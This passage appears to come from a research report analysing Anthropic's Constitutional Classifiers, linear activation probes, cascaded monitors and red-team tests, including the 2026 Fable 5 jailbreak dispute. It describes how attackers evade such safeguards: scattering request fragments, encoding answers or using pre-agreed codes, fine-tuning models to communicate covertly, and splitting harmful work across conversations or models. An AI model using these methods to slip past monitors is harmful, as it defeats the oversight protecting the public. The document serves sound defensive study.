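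This grading method can overcount success because it rewards matching details, even if the answer would not help anyone carry out the task. Long answers are likely to match more details, as are general accounts of related but harmless procedures. Sharma and colleagues concluded that participants had mainly exploited the grading rather than the classifiers. They examined high-scoring answers by hand and found that many lacked essential context, but they do not report what share of passing answers were useless.

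The method can also miss harmful answers. A correct answer that takes an unusual approach may match few of the expected details, and an encoded answer may lose points if the grader decodes it badly. In the demonstration, the grader refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed the result for 0.26% of submissions. Anthropic regraded the two participants who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth, so these errors probably did not change the number of winners.

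Anthropic also compared passing answers with those of an unguarded model. Summed over the eight questions, the average scores were 38.7 points for passing answers and about 56 for unguarded ones. Anthropic takes this as a sign that jailbreaks make answers less useful, though on the second question passing answers scored higher, 4.8 to 4.4. Because participants moved on as soon as they passed, as Anthropic acknowledges, the scores don't measure how much they could have extracted.

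### Do partial jailbreaks matter?

The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had made a universal jailbreak the goal. In his blog post *Constitutional Classifiers*, Willison (2025) argued that a jailbreak that worked on only some questions would still reveal a concerning gap.

Anthropic justifies the higher bar by arguing that making a weapon takes many steps, and that a person without expertise would need reliable help with most of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which someone with unguarded help completes each step with probability 0.95. Using their figures for the best participant in the first programme, the probability per step is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Success over 50 steps is then about 36,000 times less likely than with unguarded help, which is roughly the five orders of magnitude they report.

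The result depends heavily on the assumption that one failed step ends the project. If the person can try each step twice, with independent chances of success, the chances of completing a step rise to 0.947 and 0.9975, and the advantage over 50 steps shrinks to a factor of about 13. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people can often recover from errors, and offer the model only as an illustration. Willison's objection holds where a small amount of guidance is enough. Anthropic accepts that its protection is weaker in those cases, though it considers such threats less likely.

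### From experiment to production

In spring 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks against an updated version of its classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). It then deployed classifiers based on the method with Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), these initially covered only biological weapons. They were smaller than the classifiers in the demonstration and had a lower target for false positives, so Anthropic warned that they might be less robust. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported weaknesses in checking inputs and answers separately, and introduced a replacement that checks the whole exchange.

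## Constitutional Classifiers++ and the move to reading the whole exchange

After further red-teaming of Anthropic's first system, Cunningham and colleagues described two classes of attack that exploit its separate input and output classifiers.

In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters parts of a harmful request through a larger, harmless-looking text and has the model put them together. The input classifier reads the parts before the model has assembled them. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker has the model word or encode its answer so that it looks harmless to the output classifier. An attacker can combine the two, using reconstruction to get the request past the input classifier and obfuscation to get the answer past the output classifier.

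### What an output-only classifier cannot know

Many encoded answers contain everything a reader needs to decode them. An output-only classifier that misses one might catch it with better training or a decoder. Other answers are harmful only because of something agreed earlier in the conversation, such as a code in which ordinary words stand for other words.

Suppose 1,000 users receive the same paragraph, but one of them has set up a code with the model that turns the paragraph into dangerous instructions. A classifier that reads only the paragraph must give every copy the same score, so it can either block them all, causing 999 false positives, or let them all through, including the harmful one. A larger classifier or more training data would not help, because the copies differ only in the conversations around them.

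Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It first scores the user's prompt alone, then scores the answer so far as each batch of new tokens arrives. Caching avoids reprocessing the conversation each time.

The exchange classifier needed no special training. Cunningham and colleagues ran their usual input classifier, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, on the whole exchange. This took about 50% more compute than the previous pair of classifiers, because that pair used a smaller model to read the answers.

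Constitutional Classifiers++ also predicted that the exchange classifier would help against reconstruction, even though the input classifier already had all the fragments. When the model begins to answer, it often reassembles the fragments in a form that resembles the ciphers the classifier has learned to block, so the start of the answer can expose a request that looked harmless by itself.

An exchange classifier still depends on the arrangement appearing somewhere in the exchange. If a user divides a project among separate conversations, each may look harmless. If the model learned a code before the conversation began, the exchange won't contain the key. *Trojan-Speak* (2026) reports that people who can fine-tune a model can teach it to communicate in ways that text classifiers miss, with little loss of capability, though probes of the model's activations substantially improve the defence.

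### Screening everything cheaply

Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade to reduce the computation needed. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which makes the final decision. A false alarm from the small classifier uses some extra computation but does not block the user, so the operator can set its threshold low.

In their cascade, the first classifier was about a third of the size of the second, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier costs one unit per exchange, the average cost is

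1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units,

and the first classifier accounts for about 77% of it. The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the original exchange classifier. Much of that saving came from elsewhere, since an updated second-stage classifier, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, was three times cheaper even without a first stage.

The larger classifier never reads an exchange that the smaller one has passed as harmless. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned in an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, that an attacker might need to fool only the weaker model. On fixed test data, their cascades sometimes did slightly better than the strong classifier alone, because the first stage screened out some of that classifier's false positives. They cautioned that this advantage might disappear if attackers found the first stage easier to get past, and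 they had not tested adaptive attackers.

In the later cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming. This protects against attacks that resemble those examples.

### Reading the model's activations

The production system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score, z. This score corresponds to a probability of harm of 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 3 means about 95%.

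The activations at each token depend on all the text before it, including the user's messages, so a probe can take the whole exchange into account without processing it again. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the reduction in computation with Gemma 3, an open Google model. A probe on all the layers of the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

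Scores for single tokens are noisy, so during training the researchers averaged each score with those of the previous 15 tokens. Suppose that one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2. The average is

(8 − 15 × 2)/16 ≈ −1.4,

which is still on the harmless side. A harmful passage has to keep the scores up for longer. The same averaging could hide a very short harmful passage, and in their tests windows much longer than 16 tokens worked less well. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

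### How the loss spares harmless openings

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, although the probe has to score unfinished ones. Anthropic's first output classifier learned from the same kind of label at every prefix, which taught it to forecast how the answer would end. The probe's loss function gives each position a different weight:

L = Σ w_t · ℓ(y, z̄_t), with w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ e^(z̄_s/τ).

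Here z̄_t is the smoothed score at token t, y is the label of the exchange, and ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong probability. The sum in the denominator runs over all positions s, so the weights add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1.

If an exchange has smoothed scores of −4, 0 and 3 at three positions, their exponentials are about 0.018, 1 and 20.09, which add up to 21.10. Each position's weight is its exponential divided by this total.

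| Smoothed score | Weight | Penalty if the exchange is harmful | Penalty if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.001 | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.047 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.952 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Suppose the exchange is harmful and the −4 comes from a harmless opening. With equal weights, the average penalty would be 1.59, and the opening would cause 84% of it, so training would push the probe to score the opening as more harmful. With the softmax weights, the total penalty is only 0.08, and the opening causes about 4% of it. The probe can keep scoring the opening as harmless because it scores the later text as harmful.

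If the exchange is harmless, the same weights raise the total penalty for the mistaken score of 3 from 1.25 under equal weighting to 2.93.

The same concentration on high scores has a drawback. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with several Anthropic co-authors, reports that such probes rely heavily on a few tokens and raise false alarms when harmless text contains sensitive technical terms. The paper's alternative averages the eight highest-scoring windows and, for harmless exchanges, adds a penalty for uneven scores. With false positives fixed at 1%, it caught about 36% more harmful exchanges than strong streaming probes. The method requires more than an isolated high score, but the evidence can still come from a single short passage, because the windows overlap and eight neighbouring ones can span as few as 23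 tokens.

### Combining the probe and the classifier

In the production system, the probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If its score crosses a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

Either part can outweigh the other. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, or about a 44% probability of harm. Whether that stops the answer depends on the threshold. An evader can therefore succeed by keeping the probe's score low throughout, so that the classifier never runs, or by getting a classifier score low enough to offset a high score from the probe.

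Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe, a Haiku classifier and the two combined on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, with each set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. A probe reading all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly as few as the Haiku classifier, and did worse when it read fewer layers. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests. The combination let through fewer attacks than either alone, because the two tended to make different mistakes.

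These results probably make the combination look slightly better than it is. The researchers chose the weights using the same data they used to measure the improvement, though equal weights did almost as well. They also counted an attack as blocked if the system flagged it at any point, even if the user might already have received harmful text. And the red-teamers had written these attacks against other classifiers.

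### Fewer successful attacks, but small numbers

For a stronger test, Anthropic paid people to attack each version of the system by trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that answers more than five of the questions, with each answer scoring at least half as high as an unguarded model's. The table gives compute relative to the previous system.

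| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Compute | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

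The fall in cost is large and easy to measure. The evidence on security is much thinner, because the last rate depends on a single success. If red-teamers find vulnerabilities at random and at a steady rate, the counts follow a Poisson distribution. With 95% confidence, a count of 13 is then compatible with an expected count between 6.9 and 22.2, and a count of 1 with an expected count between 0.025 and 5.6. Dividing by the number of queries, in thousands, gives

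- 6.9/695 to 22.2/695, or about 0.010 to 0.032, for the previous system
- 0.025/198 to 5.6/198, or about 0.0001 to 0.028, for the production system

The intervals mostly overlap, but that alone does not rule out a real difference. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, and 14 successes fell at random among the 893,000 queries, the production system would have one success or none about 15% of the time.

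The case for reading the whole exchange is stronger when the results for the three newer systems are pooled. These systems had 8 of the 21 vulnerabilities, in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the previous system, they would have 8 or fewer of the 21 only about 4.5% of the time. But this calculation treats the vulnerabilities as independent, and one skilled participant might find several related ones.

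Universal jailbreaks are rarer still. Four attacks on the previous system got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, after an average of 27 hours by the participants' own estimates. One attack on the exchange classifier did the same after 100 hours, and none on the production system did in an estimated 1,736 hours. But at the previous system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce only 1.1 such attacks on average, and none about 32% of the time.

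### The tests changed along with the systems

Cunningham and colleagues do not expect the change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 to matter much, because their earlier research suggested that most of the protection comes from the classifiers. But the production probe takes the activations of the model it protects as input, so its results may carry over less well to another model.

Before testing the cascade, the researchers also replaced four of the eight questions. They gave participants the old questions and grading rubrics for practice, raised the top reward to $35,000, and shifted reward money towards attacks that worked on more questions. The practice materials and larger rewards should have made attacks more likely to succeed, which would make the later systems look worse. The new questions could have made attacks either easier or harder.

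One problem with the query counts is that they depend partly on how often the classifier refuses. Cunningham and colleagues included only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to leave out people who were using the programme for ordinary work.

According to a footnote, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. A conference abstract by Cunningham and colleagues presents the cascade as the production system and reports that no attack elicited answers to all the questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. That is accurate for the bounty programme, but the abstract omits the experts' jailbreaks.

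The improvement in refusals also depends on which earlier system is the baseline. Anthropic describes the production system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, whose published rate was 0.38%. The drop is about a third from the previous system in the red-teaming comparison, whose rate was 0.073%. The production system refused slightly more often than the exchange classifier or the cascade. Its main advantage over them was lower computation, which Anthropic puts at about 1% of the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic rolled out the upgraded approach in early 2026, before releasing Claude Fable 5.

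### Are probes harder to fool?

Anthropic argues that an attacker can trick a model's final output more easily than manipulate its internal activations. An experiment with encoded text gives this some support. He and colleagues trained models to communicate in new character-level ciphers, then applied probes trained on the original models. The probes still ranked a harmful exchange above a harmless one about 99% of the time. A model has to work out what an encoded question means to answer it, so its activations may reflect that meaning even when the visible text does not.

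Activations are still vulnerable to attack. David and colleagues showed that ordinary typing errors can disturb a probe's scores, and *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) cites research in which attackers disguised the activations themselves.

Guan and colleagues also compared probes with text classifiers on the same answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. On complete answers, the two text classifiers ranked harmful answers above harmless ones more than 99% of the time, and the four probes did so 96.5% to 98.2% of the time. On streamed answers, the best probe caught 91.3% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 1.7% of safe ones, while Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 94.8% and wrongly flagged 5.8%. Qwen3Guard-Stream typically raised its first alarm 3% of the way through an answer, compared with 14% for the probe. The test included no deliberately disguised text, so it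 mainly shows that a probe that adds very little computation can come close to a separate classifier on ordinary harmful text.

A probe's advantage might come from access to the computation that produced the answer, or simply from using a large model's representation of the text. To separate these explanations, *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) compares monitors trained on the original activations with monitors trained on activations from the same model after it had processed a reformatted or reworded copy of the text. The original activations improved the ranking measure by at most 1.4 percentage points over the best alternative.

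Their monitors were more complex than linear probes, and they were tested on detecting whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed the model's answer. If the result also holds for harmful content, an operator could get most of the benefit by running the text separately through a copy of the large model. But that would take far more compute than a probe, which uses activations the model has already computed.

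### Google's probes and very long prompts

Reconstruction attacks often hide a request inside a much larger text, so a probe's accuracy on long inputs matters. Google DeepMind published the most detailed measurements of this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). Its researchers trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google used the findings when it added probes to its public Gemini service. Unlike Anthropic's probe, the probes in the study check only the user's input.

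The researchers made long prompts by surrounding requests with entire codebases. The harmless prompts among these averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, because training an attention probe on long ones cost 22 times as much.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Reworded attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the prompt | 99.13% | 0.5% | 47.56% |
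| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 43.39% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 35.50% |
| Probe using the highest token scores | 0.4% | 7.76% | 44.78% |
| Google's selected probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier | 6.06% | 0.7% | 20.65% |

The linear probe fails because it averages scores across all tokens. A 200-token request makes up about 0.02% of a 900,000-token prompt, so its tokens' scores hardly change the average. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but the combined weight of hundreds of thousands of other tokens can still exceed the weight on the request.

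Using only the highest token scores avoids dilution, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm, as repeated checks do in a stream. To limit both problems, the selected probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then uses the highest average. A request therefore has to stand out within a window, but not across the whole prompt.

Anthropic's smoothing works in a similar way, and its probe should avoid the linear probe's near-total failure. But Cunningham and colleagues cut exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens when they analysed their probe, so their results don't show how it performs on prompts 45 times as long. Google's long prompts also don't test reconstruction, because each contains its harmful request in one piece. If the request were split into fragments, no window would contain all of it. Anthropic's probe might still detect the request when the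 model starts to assemble it in the answer, but a probe that reads only the input has finished by then.

The probe in Google's cascade classifies cases when it is confident either way and sends the uncertain ones to a language model, while Anthropic sends every high-scoring exchange to its second classifier. When the selected probe passed about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower error rate than either component alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can outperform Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty was wide, and the error measure weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

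The last column of the table is less encouraging. It covers attacks that another model rewrote as part of a story or scenario. The selected probe missed 42% of these prompts, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. A better way of combining token scores fixes dilution, but it cannot help if no token scores highly.

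### Does a disguise spoil the answer?

A disguise is less of a threat if it also makes the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy with multiple-choice science questions from GPQA Diamond. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly in plain text, compared with 32.3% and 49% under two disguises that each split up the request and obfuscated the answer.

The losses are greater than they look, because guessing among four options would score 25%. In plain text, the model scored 49.2 points above guessing. The first disguise cut this margin to 7.3 points, about 15% of its original size, and the second cut it to 24 points, about half.

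To Cunningham and colleagues, the large gap between the two disguises suggests that how much ability the model loses depends on the method, and that attackers can probably find methods that preserve more of it. One could instead argue from the same numbers that disguise is self-defeating, since anything elaborate enough to fool the classifier also confuses the model.

Earlier research had suggested this. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that some jailbreaks reduced a model's usefulness by up to 91%, while at least one did not measurably reduce it. Based on three sizes of Llama 3.1, it also found that more capable models did not lose less usefulness.

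Newer models have changed that last result. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them involving ciphers, on five sets of biology and science questions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost only 7.7%. The more capable models were better at decoding, which explains much of the difference.

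The argument that disguising text is self-defeating still holds to some extent for ciphers. Zhu and colleagues also ran the jailbreaks on 25 harmful biology prompts against Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier, with three Claude models. Most jailbreaks rarely got past the classifier. Some complex ciphers got past it 52% to 92% of the time, but they reduced the models' accuracy by about a third. An automated attack that left the question in plain language got through 92% to 100% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. The success rates include every exchange the classifier did not block, whether or not the answer was useful.

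Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend that developers not rely on lost capability when arguing that a model is safe to release. Longer tasks may still be harder to complete in disguise, because an early mistake can spoil later steps. In a preliminary test on a multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40% on average under a subset of the jailbreaks.

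## Outside tests of Claude Fable, GPT-5.5 and other deployed models

Anthropic built its first classifiers to stop answers about weapons. It now also uses classifiers to stop its models from helping with cyberattacks, which is harder because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and three days later the US government restricted the model because of a report that researchers had got past these classifiers.

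### The launch and a disputed jailbreak

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9 with Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model for selected cyber defenders that has fewer safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user received a notice. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that more than 95% of sessions never triggered this switch.

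Testers had not found a universal jailbreak before the launch, although participants in a bug bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours trying. According to SC Media, their roughly 100,000 attempts produced only two jailbreaks, each working on one specific task. But the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

Shortly after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past Fable 5's restrictions and published screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information already available to the public. It added that Pliny had bypassed the model's own refusals, which does not switch off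 the separate classifiers.

Pliny's jailbreak claim could be true in the ordinary sense of getting past the model's refusals, even if Pliny did not get past the classifiers. The only evidence in SecurityWeek's article is Pliny's screenshots and Anthropic's review of its own records, neither of which is independent.

### Amazon's report and the export controls

On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had found a way past the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes calls from at least five other companies. The next afternoon, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter placing them under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United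 States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that night.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. Anthropic reports that when it tried the same problems on other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

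Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of line with the findings. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the problem as isolated when the company could have fixed it or paused access.

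Anthropic judged the technique by what it had produced, while officials worried about the model behind the safeguards, which they considered more dangerous than any other. A technique that yields only routine work still shows that people can get past the classifier, and on June 12 nobody outside Anthropic could have known how much more it could do. Anthropic's later comparison is convincing about the cases in Amazon's report, but it is weaker evidence about what the technique might have achieved on other tasks.

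Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic does not say how many more. Anthropic says researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day, after being unavailable for about two and a half weeks.

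The 99% figure is for one known technique, after the developers had trained a classifier to stop it. The Baszta and Reflex-Guard results have the same weakness, because their developers also knew in advance which alterations they would face.

Little of this concerns split or encoded text. As Moussouris describes it, Amazon's technique relied on ordinary defensive questions, so it mainly tested where Anthropic had drawn the line between permitted and forbidden help. Pliny's screenshots mainly concerned the model's refusals. The export controls and their removal were political decisions and don't measure how well the classifiers worked.

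### Blocking requests that are probably harmless

Even before Amazon's report, Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls these requests a safety margin, and made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In a later post, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity work into four categories. The classifiers are supposed to block prohibited uses, such as making ransomware, and high-risk work that defenders also do, such as developing exploits. They are supposed to allow clearly benign work, such as debugging. The fourth category is low-risk work with both offensive and defensive uses. The classifiers block a large fraction of this work, and the safety margin lies mostly here.

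Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, clearly harmful requests score at least 0.8, and the operator blocks everything above 0.4. If someone finds a wording that lowers every score by 0.2, a borderline request drops from 0.5 to 0.3 and gets through, but a clearly harmful one still scores at least 0.6 and is still blocked. Anthropic considers the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June to be minor ones of this kind.

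The argument depends on the disguise lowering scores by less than the width of the margin, and encoding can lower them by much more. In the Reflex-Guard test, leaving one encoding undecoded cut the average score of harmful prompts from 0.63 to 0.09. A drop that size would cross the whole margin in this example, although scores from different classifiers are not strictly comparable. A wide margin therefore helps most when the disguise leaves the text legible to the classifier and lowers scores only somewhat.

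A margin also does little to stop someone who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking parts. Each part may score low because it is harmless by itself, and the operator could catch it only by blocking a lot of ordinary programming.

Anthropic has since narrowed the restrictions. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.1 also lets any user search source code for vulnerabilities, so some of what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do in June may no longer count as getting past the safeguards.

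### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The June dispute was hard to settle partly because companies and governments had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, has drafted a scale that scores jailbreaks on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Widely available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
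| Breadth | On how many kinds of attack does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns it into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | It takes months of specialist work, or its finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

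The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level from 0 to 4, where each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it, for example if the jailbreak becomes materially worse when combined with other known weaknesses.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, however public or easy to use it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021 would have scored high, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

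By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, that technique would probably get level 0 too, since weaker models could do everything it was shown to do. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is sensible, because withholding what anyone can get elsewhere protects nobody. But a tester who has just found a jailbreak may have tried it on only a few tasks, and the score for capability gain is only as reliable as that sample. The officials had a similar worry in June. A cautious reviewer could use the power to raise the level until more testing was done, though this would mean treating some trivial findings as serious.

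The scale is also hard to apply when work is split across requests. If the developer allows every request, it is unclear whether anyone has jailbroken the model, even if the parts later add up to an attack.

### Harmful work in permitted pieces

Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards combine a probe with a larger classifier, like the production system that Cunningham and colleagues described. Anthropic hired outside organisations to attack these safeguards. One, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours on the model and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and did not get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 candidate breaks.

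Anthropic reviewed the records and concluded that one of the 11 attempts was plainly work that its policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split the work into requests that the policy permits individually. Six of these ten produced no working exploit. In the remaining four, the testers obtained an exploit with the help of a less capable model, which supplied the critical steps.

That is about one completed exploit for every 18 hours of work. Anthropic notes that the successful approaches took a lot of manual effort and worked only on the tasks they were made for. It also expects that less capable models would produce comparable results unaided, in which case Fable 5.1 would have added nothing important. This is plausible, since the weaker model did the most dangerous part, but Anthropic reports no test of it. In a direct test, the same people would spend the same number of hours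 on the four tasks using only the weaker model. If they succeeded less often, Fable 5.1 would have contributed to an attack without giving any forbidden answers.

Two other organisations had less success. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker obtained no working exploits in 24 software scenarios, and useful information for only 2 of 200 questions. Both of those questions concerned work that also has legitimate uses, and the attacker failed on all 100 plainly harmful questions. If those 100 were a random sample of harmful questions, the same attacker's true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, with 95% confidence.

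Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, meaning one at the top of its severity scale. Less severe ones may exist, and Anthropic does not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust.

### Monitoring across conversations

Better training of the classifier would not solve the problem of work divided across conversations. The argument for reading the whole exchange, and not just the answer, also applies to reading several conversations together. If an attacker and an honest programmer have identical conversations with a model, a classifier that reads only one conversation cannot tell them apart. The two users differ in their other conversations or in what they do with the answers.

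In the ten attempts where Trajectory Labs divided the task, Fable 5.1 never received the overall goal. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal, so the classifier could recognise it when it was explicit.

How much a company can do depends on which accounts and models handle the other pieces. If one account sends all the requests, the company has every piece and only needs to consider them together. If the requests come from several accounts, it must first work out that the accounts are connected. If part of the work goes to another company's model, or to a model on the user's own computer, no single company has all the pieces. In the four completed exploits, the critical steps came from the other model, so even a complete record of Fable 5.1's conversations would have lacked them.

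OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that someone could assemble an attack from steps that are each allowed, using several sessions, accounts or products. OpenAI therefore assesses cyber risk over whole operations and campaigns. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company improved its safeguards' ability to use context from other conversations. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk, monitors use a wider context and the model refuses more.

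OpenAI already acted on whole accounts before Astra. When an account reaches a set level of cyber risk, it may get an automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI can then monitor the account more, block more of its requests, or ban the account. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI restrict one person without cutting off the product's other users.

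Anthropic changed its data policy for the same purpose and now keeps all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and comparably capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. Anthropic says that the data will help it detect new jailbreaks and attacks that operate across many requests, that it will not train models on the data, and that it logs every time an employee views it. Customers still lose privacy, and almost all of them have done nothing wrong.

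Combining weak evidence from many conversations can work, but it needs care. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and that each of an account's suspicious conversations is three times as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest user. If the conversations are independent pieces of evidence, five of them raise the odds by a factor of 3^5, or 243. The probability that the account belongs to an attacker is then

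243/(243 + 9,999) ≈ 0.024,

or about 2.4%. That is enough to justify a closer look but far too little to justify a ban. The true figure would probably be lower, because the conversations are not independent. An honest security engineer who asks one such question is likely to ask many more. This is a good reason to respond in stages, as OpenAI does, and to give verified defenders separate access.

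Reviews of this kind often come after the user has received the text, so they cannot stop that text as a streaming classifier can, but they can still stop the next piece. In the earlier example of the woman's name, street and empty house, withholding the last detail would have been enough, and the same may be true of a project spread over several days.

Neither Anthropic's announcement nor *Path to Astra* gives a detection rate for attacks spread over several conversations. The closest published test covers a different subject, self-harm and violence. OpenAI evaluated Astra with a safeguard that combines safety signals across conversations, using difficult cases in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, and reports significant gains for Astra. However, a person in distress is usually not trying to hide the connection between conversations.

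### From ten minutes to seven hours

UK AISI has tested more companies' safeguards than any of the contractors in the Fable tests, and its results are less reassuring. In its review of models released up to October 2025, it reported finding a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. The answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

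Jailbreaking now takes more effort, at least against the best-protected systems. UK AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in ten minutes with a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took more than seven hours, about forty times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The institute attributes the increase to extra layers of protection, including Anthropic's classifiers, and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

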